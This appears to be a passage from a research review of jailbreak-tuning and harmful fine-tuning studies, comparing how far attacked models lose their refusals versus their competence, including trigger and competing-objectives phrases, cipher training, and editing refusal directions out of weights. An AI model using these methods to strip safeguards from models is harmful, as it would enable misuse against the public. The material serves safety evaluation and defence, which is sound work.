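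The separate ratings for GPT-4 include refusals, and a polite refusal can be convincing. The model's replies averaged 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 for convincingness after plain harmful fine-tuning, but only about 4.0 with the competing-objectives phrase. The plainly fine-tuned model refused about nine requests in ten, so its higher rating mostly describes its refusals and doesn't show that the phrase made the answers worse.

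A second set of GPT-4 results allows a rough check. Murphy and colleagues also compared the competing-objectives phrase with plain harmful fine-tuning at four different amounts of harmful data, again at three points in training. For these twelve comparisons they give only the differences in refusal rate and score. Suppose that both models' answers have the same quality q, and that c₁ and c₀ are the shares of requests they answer. Then

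difference in score = q × c₁ − q × c₀ = q × (c₁ − c₀).

The refusal rate was 47 percentage points lower on average and the score was 0.37 higher, which gives a q of about 0.79, close to the 0.75 in the table. If the phrase had made the answers much better as well as more frequent, the scores should have risen more.

For the newer models, we know only the limits on the share of requests answered and the quality of the answers. GPT-4o with a style instruction scored 0.7 on average, so both must be at least 0.7. If its answers after plain harmful fine-tuning were equally good, it answered at most half of the requests. This is plausible because Bowen and colleagues had found that refusal rates could be 40 or more percentage points lower after jailbreak-tuning than after plain fine-tuning on otherwise identical data. After one version of jailbreak-tuning, GPT-4o refused as few as 3.6% of requests.

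Murphy and colleagues also plotted each score against the share of requests answered for all seven main models. The two were closely correlated except for ciphers and low-resource languages. A strong correlation is partly built into StrongREJECT because a refusal always scores zero. Still, if the other additions had made the answers much better or worse, their scores should have departed from the pattern too. GPT-4o's score therefore probably doubled mostly because the model refused fewer requests.

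### Answers in a cipher or a rare language

The cipher row of the table clearly shows that a model can become more willing to answer but give poorer answers. GPT-4 answered as many requests with the cipher as with the competing-objectives phrase, but the quality of its answers was 0.44 instead of 0.75.

The same loss appears with larger amounts of harmful data. In twelve comparisons with plain harmful fine-tuning, cipher-trained models refused 31 points less often on average but scored only 0.10 higher. With the largest amount of data, the cipher-trained model refused 17 points less often at one stage of training and 24 points less often at the next, but scored at most 0.01 higher. At another setting, it refused less often at all three stages but scored slightly lower, so an attacker would have received more answers with less total value.

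The newer models showed the same pattern. After training with ciphers or low-resource languages, they scored much lower than expected from their refusal rates, and Murphy and colleagues think the encodings and languages probably made the answers worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed unable to learn one of the ciphers. Some of the apparent loss of quality may come from the grading, because a judge model can also have trouble with text in a rare language, or with a faulty decoding or translation.

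How much jailbreak-tuning reduces a model's competence therefore depends on what the model has to do to satisfy the added instruction. A trigger requires nothing more once the model has learned to recognise it, and a style instruction requires only a change of tone. But to answer in a cipher, the model has to keep encoding correctly while it works out what to write. The resulting loss of competence resembles the jailbreak tax that ciphers impose when attackers use them in prompts.

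The loss of answer quality from ciphers and rare languages may not last, either. Murphy and colleagues point out that these attacks could become more threatening with models that handle such inputs better. The later results on jailbreak prompts support this, since stronger Claude models lost less of their accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues expect future models to keep still more of it. A 2023 model's poor answers are therefore weak evidence of what a current model would write after the same training.

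### The MMLU check

StrongREJECT shows little about whether a model has kept its knowledge, so Murphy and colleagues also gave the four main OpenAI models 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. GPT-4.1 identified which option each model had chosen. The questions included the same additions as the harmful requests, so the test covers any distraction from the added phrase as well as the damage from fine-tuning.

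After jailbreak-tuning, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about as well as the original models. GPT-4.1 mini did worse after every type of fine-tuning. In all four models, jailbreak-tuning preserved accuracy at least as well as plain harmful fine-tuning, so the jailbreak added to the training data is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1 mini's loss. Murphy and colleagues suggest that some models may need different training settings.

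Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreak prompts best at preventing refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's MMLU accuracy. By contrast, fine-tuning with an added phrase can apparently make a model highly compliant without that loss. One possible reason is that the model learns to handle the phrase easily during training. Another is that fine-tuning lets attackers use simple additions that would be too weak to work as prompts, instead of the elaborate wording that lowers accuracy.

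An accuracy of 80% on 570 questions has a margin of error of just over three percentage points either way, so the test could miss a small loss. Earlier research suggests there might be one. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023) reports that two Llama-2 chat models trained with a trigger fell from 46.3% to 44.3% and from 52.5% to 50.5% on a larger sample of MMLU questions. Small open-weight models may lose more. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found an average loss of 13.4% across a range of tests.

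The format of the test also makes a loss harder to detect. Murphy and colleagues told the models to begin with the letter of the right answer and limited the length of the replies. A model that can still choose between four options may have become worse at writing long instructions or reasoning through a problem in several steps. If jailbreak-tuning, like jailbreak prompts, harms reasoning most, a test of short answers would underestimate the damage.

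The researchers also left one of the ciphers out of the MMLU results, because the models applied it inconsistently and a wrong letter could have been marked correct. This was sensible, but it excluded one of the attacks most likely to have reduced ability. They did not report MMLU results for the Gemini or Claude models.

### The "evil twin" claim

Murphy and colleagues warn that every fine-tunable model has an "equally capable" evil twin. The evidence that this twin would be willing to give harmful answers is much stronger than the evidence that it would be as capable as the original model.

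Competing-objectives additions brought models from all three companies close to the top of the StrongREJECT scale. A model can score that high only by answering nearly every request. The results were consistent across several models and versions of the attack, although the tests covered only 60 requests and the harmful training data came mainly from one collection. "Evil twin" seems a fair description of how readily these models answered harmful questions when the request included the added phrase.

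Equal capability is harder to establish, mostly for reasons given in the paper's limitations section. StrongREJECT does not check whether answers are correct or complete, MMLU is only a proxy for harmful ability, and the best attacks already score close to the maximum. Murphy and colleagues say that once every attacked model is willing to help, the main question is how capable it is, and they call this unsolved.

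A high harmfulness score can be badly misleading, as one of their earlier experiments shows. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025), an interim report on the same project, describes several versions of the attack on R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One version scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. Dividing the first figure by the share answered gives an apparent quality of about 0.95, which is almost perfect. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the attack had completely eliminated the model's reasoning and that the quality was much worse.

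They then read the answers from the lower-scoring version they had chosen as their main result. These were typically detailed, and some included reasoning. So a model can still write detailed answers after the attack, but choosing by score alone would have favored the damaged version. The same problem affects the GPT-4 calculations above, which separate willingness from rated quality, because the rating may not reflect a serious loss of ability.

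"Equally capable" is also not literally true of GPT-4.1 mini, whose MMLU scores fell. The paper's tests leave out long agent tasks, where the loss may be larger. The claim also does not distinguish between additions, although the cipher versions clearly gave weaker answers than the others. An attacker would presumably choose an addition that works well, so the claim is best read as describing the most successful versions of the attack.

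The claim is easier to defend as an assumption for assessing risk than as a measurement. *Illusory Safety* recommends evaluating models before as well as after safety training, and assuming that an attacked model will help with anything at its full ability. A company can adopt this assumption without proving that the attacked model is exactly as capable as the original, because it only needs to avoid underestimating the danger. But an attacker might also train the model to be better at a dangerous subject, as OpenAI did in its tests of gpt-oss, so the original model's ability is not a strict upper limit.

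### Why an added phrase matters

Murphy and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the effect of an added phrase. In *Illusory Safety*, they suggested that it concentrates training on one weak point in the model's safeguards, whereas plain harmful fine-tuning spreads the training over many different requests. This suggestion fits the finding that competing-objectives additions help most when there is enough training for some effect but not enough for every attack to succeed. It doesn't obviously explain why an unrelated trigger helped on GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not consistently on Llama and Qwen. The researchers wonder whether the results differ because some models are stronger than others.

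The wording of the addition clearly has some influence. Additions that worked better as prompts on the original models also tended to produce higher scores after jailbreak-tuning, but few had much effect as prompts, so the correlation depends on the few that did. Triggers and style instructions are not jailbreaks on their own, yet they still raised the scores of several models, so an addition apparently doesn't need to weaken refusals by itself to make the fine-tuning more effective.

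*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) may explain why the new behaviour stays tied to the phrase. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish answers less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

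A phrase that already pushes a model towards compliance could work in a similar way. The harmful answers would be less surprising when the phrase is present, so training on them would do less to make the model compliant everywhere else. This matches the results for GPT-4, which behaved much as it had before jailbreak-tuning when the researchers left the phrase out. But it doesn't explain why compliance is so strong when the phrase is present. The explanation also fits triggers poorly, because Tan and colleagues found in a test with insecure code that an unrelated trigger did not stop bad behaviour from spreading, while instructions that described the behaviour did.

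Murphy and colleagues also don't know why different models often end up with similar scores after jailbreak-tuning but widely varying scores after plain harmful fine-tuning. This is probably partly because models that all score near the maximum can't differ by much. Models also learn from harmful examples at different speeds. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open-weight models in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* and found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. A fixed amount of plain harmful data could therefore leave some models only partly changed while others have almost stopped refusing.

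The explanation could matter for competence as well as willingness. If a phrase lets the model learn to comply through a smaller or more local change to its weights, jailbreak-tuning might damage its other abilities less than plain harmful fine-tuning. The MMLU results are compatible with this, since jailbreak-tuned models did as well as plainly fine-tuned ones or better. To test it properly, researchers would have to train both kinds of model until they refuse equally rarely, then compare them on long tasks with checkable answers.

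## TamperBench and the comparison at equal retained ability

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues applied harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak-tuning and benign fine-tuning to the same 21 open-weight models and scored all the results in the same way. To limit the effect of differences in ability on the comparison, they counted an attacked model only if it had kept most of its accuracy on a general exam. They used the most harmful model that passed to represent the attack.

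### Forty runs for each attack

The models are small, with at most eight billion parameters, and come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Most are in pairs of a base model, which has had only pretraining, and a post-trained model, which its developer has also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Five more models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences against tampering.

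Six of the nine attacks use harmful training data. Two of these are plain harmful fine-tuning. One adjusts all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. A third is harmful fine-tuning in a second language. The other three are kinds of jailbreak-tuning that Murphy and colleagues introduced, with a trigger, a style instruction or a competing-objectives phrase. Two more attacks are benign, using full and LoRA fine-tuning on passages from books. The ninth attack disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing any weights, and its effect on the larger models was comparatively mild.

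For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings. After every run, the researchers measured the StrongREJECT score, H, and the accuracy on MMLU-Pro, A. They then reported

the highest H among runs with A ≥ 0.9 × A₀,

where A₀ is the model's accuracy before the attack. Qwen3-8B, which starts at 59%, would have to stay above about 53%.

The search program optimized only for a high H, and the researchers applied the limit afterwards. If the most harmful settings also damage a model badly, the program will use many of its 40 runs on models that the limit excludes. An attacker who searched for a competent model from the start might score somewhat higher than the published results.

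### Why harmfulness alone is misleading

Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has up to ten options, so this model had lost most of its measurable ability. Llama-3-8B-ReFAT, one of the models with an added defence, fell from 40% to zero under full fine-tuning. Zero is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the grading program could read. Both models still scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT.

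Hossain and colleagues also tried a looser limit, which allowed a 20% loss of accuracy instead of 10%. Harmfulness scores rose further, by at least ten percentage points for the post-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. This is some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can trade competence for apparent harmfulness, though the higher scores are only a judge model's ratings of answers from weaker models.

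Some attacks avoid the trade-off. Even under the 10% limit, every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.68, and every model with more than a billion parameters had one that raised it above 0.77. Since neither compliance nor quality can be lower than the average score, those larger models answered at least 77% of the requests, with an average quality of at least 0.77. An attacker willing to try several attacks can apparently make a small open-weight model comply while keeping most of its original ability.

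Developers can also try to make harmful fine-tuning damage a model's general ability. A defence called SDD aims to do this by training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. When Hossain and colleagues reimplemented SDD, it resisted fine-tuning on a very small harmful dataset. After fine-tuning on larger harmful datasets, the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell, as SDD's designers intended. The reimplementation's results did not exactly match those in the original SDD paper.

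### Small gaps between the harmful methods

Under the 10% limit, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning had the highest average StrongREJECT score, at 0.84. The two forms of plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and 0.81, and the other harmful variants averaged between 0.76 and 0.79.

The differences at the top are small compared with how much results vary by chance between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

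A range of 0.09 over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. If each of the 21 models in TamperBench had independent noise of that size, the average for one attack would have a standard error of 0.04 / √21, or about 0.009. The difference between two attacks would have a standard error of about 0.012, so a gap would need to be about 0.024 to be unlikely by chance. The lead of 0.02 over plain harmful fine-tuning could therefore easily be luck, but the gap of 0.08 between the highest and lowest averages probably isn't.

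This is only a rough guide, because Fraser and colleagues measured compliance after benign fine-tuning, not StrongREJECT scores after an attack, and most of their results varied less. Keeping the best of 40 runs also changes the amount of noise. But many of the 21 models are close relatives, so they provide less independent evidence than 21 unrelated models would.

The choice of training data could also produce gaps of this size. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best runs of plain LoRA fine-tuning scored around 0.63, compared with around 0.70 when the set of harmful examples was much larger, with similar MMLU-Pro accuracy. This 0.07 gain is more than three times the lead of competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, and it required no jailbreak phrase.

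The ranking differs slightly between versions of the paper. An earlier version mixed a small share of harmful examples into harmless text for jailbreak-tuning, as Murphy and colleagues had done, and all three kinds of jailbreak-tuning typically produced the largest increases in harmfulness. The later version, which gives the averages above, used only harmful data for jailbreak-tuning, and only the competing-objectives kind ranked above plain harmful fine-tuning.

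The trigger and style methods lost their lead without the harmless text, which is a little surprising because removing it had raised the scores of the jailbreak-tuned Gemini models. One possible explanation is that an added phrase helps most when harmful examples are scarce. Murphy and colleagues had seen the attacks converge at the heaviest training settings on two small open-weight models, and a search over 40 combinations will tend to find those settings. TamperBench therefore compares roughly the best that each method can do. Even if that gap is small, jailbreak-tuning could have a large advantage when the harmful data is limited or diluted.

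The choice between full and LoRA fine-tuning matters even less. In the earlier version, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, at comparable or better MMLU-Pro accuracy. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least 14 of 21 comparisons by chance about 19% of the time, and the 14 here include ties. LoRA needs fewer computing resources.

### Refusals and answer quality after an attack

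Hossain and colleagues rated answers using GPT-4o-mini with StrongREJECT's written instructions. An appendix to the earlier version of the paper gives the separate ratings for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The table below shows averages over the malicious attacks. The last column is the average of the two quality ratings, specificity and convincingness, after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

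| Model after attack | Requests answered | Specificity (1–5) | Convincingness (1–5) | Quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 81% | 4.44 | 4.47 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 85% | 4.58 | 4.64 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 88% | 4.72 | 4.78 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 81% | 4.60 | 4.67 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90% | 4.68 | 4.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 77% | 4.32 | 4.39 | 0.84 |

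For the post-trained Llama model, multiplying the share answered by the quality gives 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.77, the average score Hossain and colleagues report. The same calculation matches the reported scores of the other three eight-billion-parameter models to within rounding. The quality ratings therefore seem to cover only the answers that weren't refusals, unlike the GPT-4 ratings in Murphy and colleagues' study.

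When these attacked models answered, the judge usually rated the answers close to the maximum. The models still refused 10% to 23% of the requests, even after a search for the most harmful settings, though some of these may be failed attempts, which StrongREJECT also counts as refusals. With quality at about 0.9, a gap of 0.02 between two attacks could come from a difference of just over two percentage points in refusals, or about seven of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, even if the answers were equally good.

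After the attacks, post-trained Llama models scored higher than their base versions, while post-trained Qwen3 models scored lower than theirs. Hossain and colleagues attribute the Llama result to better answers, because refusal rates were similar. In the table's results for the eight-billion-parameter models, better answers and fewer refusals seem to contribute about equally. The post-trained model's answers were about 5% better, and it answered about 5% more of the requests. Their explanation fits the one-billion-parameter models better, since the post-trained model refused 20% of requests and the base model 23%, but their specificity ratings were 4.35 and 3.90.

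Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and the attacks seem to leave much of that skill in place, which is partly why the post-trained Llama model is more useful to an attacker than the base model. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models before and after LoRA fine-tuning. Before the attack, the base version of Llama-3-8B often continued the request instead of answering it. After the attack, it still did so in three of the ten cases without giving any answer, while the post-trained version answered all ten directly. Ten answers per model is a very small sample, and a direct answer could still be a safe one, but these results agree with the ratings.

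For Qwen3, both parts of the score moved in the opposite direction. At eight billion parameters, the post-trained model answered fewer requests than the base model (81% compared with 88%), and its answers were slightly worse. The difference was much larger at 1.7 billion parameters, where the attacked post-trained model refused 45% of requests, compared with 13% for the base model, and its specificity rating was 3.39, compared with 4.55.

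Hossain and colleagues don't establish why the families differ. One clue is that the base version of Qwen3-4B already behaved somewhat like an assistant before any attack, refusing four of the ten requests and answering five. If Qwen's pretraining data includes many instructions and answers, post-training would add less skill for an attacker to exploit, and its main effect on these scores could be stronger refusals. The limit on lost accuracy could separately explain the loss of quality. The post-trained Qwen3 models were among those whose harmfulness rose most when the researchers loosened this limit, so at 10% it may have excluded the settings that worked best on them.

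A low score after an attack does not necessarily mean that a model has strong safeguards. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter one. It refused 15% of requests, only slightly more than the larger model's 12%. Dividing each score by the share of requests answered gives a quality of 0.81 for the small model and 0.94 for the large one, so the small model scored lower mostly because its answers were weaker.

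All of these results depend on the judge. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned small evaluator, the differences between base and post-trained models kept the same direction. But the average for the post-trained Qwen3-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed at 0.77, so the gap between the two models grew from 0.03 to 0.20. Changing the judge can therefore shift scores by several times the gaps between the leading attacks, although an error that affected every attack on a model equally would not change their ranking.

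### Benign fine-tuning at its most harmful

The gap between malicious and benign fine-tuning is much larger. In the later version of the paper, malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 and benign ones 0.35, a gap of 0.50. In the earlier version, the malicious average was 0.77 and the benign average was at least 0.41, a gap of at most 0.36. Noise between training runs or a modest change in the data would not easily account for a gap this large.

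The averages alone don't show whether the benignly fine-tuned models refused more or gave worse answers. For example, they could have answered about 39% of the requests with an average quality of about 0.90, like that of the attacked models in the table, or 85% of the requests with an average quality of only about 0.41. Earlier results from models fine-tuned on everyday instructions favour the explanation that the models refused more often.

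But TamperBench used book passages, which may do more damage to helpfulness. When Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on text from books, it often repeated or evaded the question. StrongREJECT would count many such replies as refusals, although the model hasn't declined anything. The limit on lost accuracy removes the most damaged models but might not remove those that reply this way, since a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still tend to drift into fiction when asked for a long answer.

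Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Dolly and used an automatic tool from Google to rate the toxicity of the hate speech the models then wrote. The Llama model's compliance with harmful requests in general rose as training continued, but the average toxicity of its hate speech changed little from the original model. For a Mistral model, both average and maximum toxicity rose. The Llama result looks like a change in willingness alone, while the Mistral result suggests that the content can also become more toxic. However, toxicity is a poor measure of competence, because writing an insult takes no expertise.

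The benign fine-tuning average of 0.35 overstates how harmful a model usually becomes when a business fine-tunes it, because the researchers chose the most harmful of 40 runs. A business would choose the run that did best at its own task. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose runs by task performance, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to its original level. But they used different training data, and shares of unsafe answers aren't on the same scale as StrongREJECT scores.

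Training settings alone can make a large difference to how harmful a fine-tuned model becomes. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless examples selected for the damage they do, higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, raised harmfulness until it levelled off. They suggest gentler training as a simple precaution. A search for the most harmful settings will therefore tend to find high learning rates that a cautious developer would tend to avoid.

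This method of selection makes the gap between benign and malicious fine-tuning more convincing, because the benign attacks also had 40 chances to produce a harmful model and their best results were still far below those of the malicious attacks. With ordinary settings, the benign scores would presumably be even lower. An attacker has good reason to search for the most harmful settings, so the malicious scores are closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

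The amount of erosion also depends on the model. In the earlier version, the benign attacks averaged 0.34 on Qwen3-8B and between 0.41 and 0.62 on the Llama-3-8B models, but the malicious attacks brought Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to nearly the same level. Some models also score high before any tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.65 and reached 0.89 under the worst attack.

### Damage that the limit can miss

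The limit guarantees that a model has kept at least 90% of its measured accuracy. This rules out a severe loss of exam ability in TamperBench's chosen models, but two attacks could have the same harmfulness score even if one left accuracy unchanged and the other reduced it by 9%. To compare how much the attacks reduce accuracy, one could measure the accuracy lost at the same level of harmfulness, or plot accuracy against harmfulness for every run, as Hossain and colleagues did for plain LoRA fine-tuning on one model.

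Measurement error makes the 10% limit less precise than it looks. The researchers used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions in the earlier version, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets about 44% right, or 62 questions, so it can lose only about six correct answers before it fails the limit. The margin of error on that score is about eight percentage points, almost twice the permitted loss of 4.4 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, but with 40 attempts for each attack, some damaged models will still pass by luck and some undamaged ones will fail.

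The limit also depends on each model's own starting point, so models that meet it can differ widely in ability. TAR, a defence intended to make refusals harder to remove, lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.21. But the defended model scored 16% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 44% for the original, so an attacked version could meet the limit with a score of about 14%.

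Part of TAR's drop in score came from formatting. In 22% of its responses, the model didn't give an answer letter, and the grading program marked these as wrong. When a judge model graded the responses instead, the score rose from 16% to 24%, still far below the original model's 44%. The defence had damaged both the model's ability to follow instructions and its ability to answer correctly.

A similar problem can make benign fine-tuning look more destructive than it is. While testing another defence, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of mostly ordinary instruction data and saw a large drop in MMLU-Pro accuracy. The prompt included several worked examples before the real question, and the model was repeating the reasoning and answer from one of them. This failure would make the model less useful for many tasks, but it doesn't show that the model had lost its knowledge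 of the subject. TamperBench's limit would exclude such a model from the comparison even if it could still write a competent answer to a plain request.

MMLU-Pro is also a proxy for abilities that the limit doesn't check. Hossain and colleagues report agreement of 79–89% between it and other measures of ability. That is good enough for a rough filter, but a model could still pass after losing a skill that matters for a particular harmful task. In the earlier version, they compared changes in several test scores across 16 attacked versions of Qwen3-4B and its base model. Changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy closely tracked changes in following precise instructions and writing short Python programs, but only loosely tracked changes on competition mathematics. They attribute the weaker link to the mathematics test's narrow subject and strict marking.

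Another reason may be that competition mathematics requires many correct steps in a row, so a small loss of reliability at each step can make the final answer wrong. Jailbreak prompts reduced accuracy most on questions that needed reasoning. If fine-tuning does the same, a model could stay within the limit on MMLU-Pro while becoming noticeably worse at long technical work.

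## Jailbreak-tuned models compared with models whose refusals were edited out

TamperBench kept only the jailbreak-tuned models that retained at least 90% of their exam accuracy. In April 2026, Halloran jailbreak-tuned six open-weight models without this selection and gave them a wider range of tests. The models lost a good deal of ability, especially on tasks that required writing an answer instead of choosing one. This is the strongest evidence so far that jailbreak-tuning can reduce competence, but the study's design makes it hard to tell which part of the training caused the loss.

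### Six models, each changed in two ways

Halloran used six models, three ordinary ones with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and their three reasoning counterparts, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Halloran jailbreak-tuned one copy of each model and used weight orthogonalization to remove the refusal signal from another copy's weights. Since the edit involves no training, the edited copies show what happens to a model's ability when it loses refusals without being fine-tuned.

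In the table, the refusal rates come from StrongREJECT requests, and the last two columns give the average relative loss over seven tests of general ability.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, jailbreak-tuned | Refusals, edited | Ability lost, jailbreak-tuned | Ability lost, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
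| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Each method cut refusals more on three of the six models, so neither was clearly better at making models willing to comply. The refusal rates are a bit uncertain, though. Halloran used StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned evaluator, which returns a single combined score, so some weak answers may have counted as refusals. Halloran also doesn't state whether the test requests included the jailbreak phrase from training. When Murphy and colleagues left the phrase out, their jailbreak-tuned GPT-4 behaved much as it had before the attack. If Halloran left it out too, the jailbreak-tuned models were more willing than the table suggests.

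### Larger losses in writing than in multiple choice

On average, the jailbreak-tuned models lost 13.4% of their general ability and the edited models lost 2.2%. Halloran writes that jailbreak-tuning caused the larger loss in all the models, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B is an exception.

On each of the six multiple-choice ability tests, the jailbreak-tuned models' average accuracy fell by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, including 7.6 points on MMLU. The average fell by 29.8 points on the seventh test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer, such as a minimum length. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score dropped from 79.9 to 30.9 after jailbreak-tuning, while the copy with its refusals edited out scored 80.3. IFEval accounts for almost half of the overall loss, and without it the average loss would be 8.7% instead of 13.4%.

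The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B fell only from 38.0 to 37.4 on IFEval. But the ordinary version started at 86.8, so the test may be a poor measure of the reasoning model's skill. That would help explain why the model seemed to lose so little.

Halloran also asked the models to summarise city council meetings, and GPT-4o checked the summaries against the transcripts. The share of summaries with factual inconsistencies rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points after jailbreak-tuning and fell by 1.7 after editing. In the worst case, the share for the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.3% to 91.3%.

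This looks more like a failure to do the task properly than a loss of facts, since everything the model needs is in the transcript. Most of the models' training consisted of continuing passages from books, and a model that continues a meeting transcript with invented dialogue would fail a consistency check. Halloran did not test this explanation, but it would fit the low IFEval scores, because a model that has learned to continue a text would be less likely to treat part of it as an instruction.

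Results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, are harder to interpret. The error rate rose by 8.9 points after jailbreak-tuning and 3.6 after editing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) also found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that edited models did worse on this test. They point out that its questions cover subjects close to what models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, so some of the extra errors may come from the missing refusals rather than lost knowledge.

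### Mixed results on offensive tasks

Halloran used two tests of harmful ability. One measures how often a model can get another model to help with a harmful goal, and the other how often a model's answers would help with a requested cyber attack.

On the first test, Halloran tried every model against two targets, which gives twelve comparisons with the originals for each method. The edited models did better than the originals in all twelve, while the jailbreak-tuned models did worse in six. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest relative fall after jailbreak-tuning, with its success against one target dropping from 64.6% to 35.2%. But jailbreak-tuning raised Qwen2.5-14B's success against the other target from 37.2% to 78.0%, while the edited copy reached only 46.2%.

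Some of the poor results almost certainly reflect lost competence. After jailbreak-tuning, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B refused about half as many StrongREJECT requests as the edited copy. Yet it succeeded 49.5% of the time against the first target and 45.6% against the second, while the edited copy succeeded 77.5% and 88.5% of the time. If unwillingness were the problem, the edited copy should have done worse, because it refused more often.

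The reasoning models may have partly stopped reasoning. In *Illusory Safety*, one version of the attack stopped a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from reasoning, and Halloran's reasoning Llama is a smaller model from the same series. Training on book passages and direct answers could plausibly have had a similar effect here, and the loss of reasoning would hurt most on a task that benefits from planning.

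The cyber attack test is a weaker measure of competence. Before any tampering, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of the StrongREJECT requests but gave helpful answers to 98.1% of the cyber attack requests. Either these requests rarely trigger refusals in that model or the judge, GPT-4o, is lenient. In both cases, the model had almost no room to improve. Jailbreak-tuning raised the score of the ordinary Qwen3-4B from 67.7% to 97.8%, which could be due to greater willingness alone, and lowered the score of its reasoning counterpart from 80.5% to 60.1%. The edited copies scored higher than the jailbreak-tuned ones on all six models, but by 0.2 points or less on two of them.

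Halloran concludes that jailbreak-tuning is ineffective at producing capable malicious assistants. That conclusion is too strong even for the models tested, because the jailbreak-tuned Qwen2.5-14B did well on the first test. The comparison also somewhat favours editing. Arditi and colleagues designed the editing method to adapt to each model and change its other behaviour as little as possible, whereas Halloran used one training setup for all six models and didn't adjust it to protect their abilities.

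### What editing shows about the cause

The three ordinary models lost an average of 0.3% of their ability after their refusals were edited out and 16.1% after jailbreak-tuning, although editing removed more refusals from two of them. Something in the fine-tuning other than the removal of refusals must therefore have caused most of the loss after jailbreak-tuning.

Other studies also found that editing out refusals has little effect on benchmark accuracy. Arditi and colleagues introduced the method and applied it to 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For the largest model in each of five families, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.5 points on school mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports changes of at most 2.1 points on MMLU across six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Removing a randomly chosen direction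 from the same models, as a control, also had little effect.

These are mostly multiple-choice results, which could miss the kind of damage Halloran found. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) also covers writing. In that study, editing changed the IFEval score by at most one point, and the share of summaries that softened the details of a case fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. The original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the edited one kept. So editing can make some summaries more faithful, whereas jailbreak-tuning damaged Halloran's models.

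Editing out refusals has side effects that ordinary ability tests may not detect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), whose title uses a popular name for the method, reports that edited models from two families made more optimistic decisions and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Weaker instruction-following did not explain the change. A model that sounds surer than it should could mislead its user, even if its test scores have not fallen.

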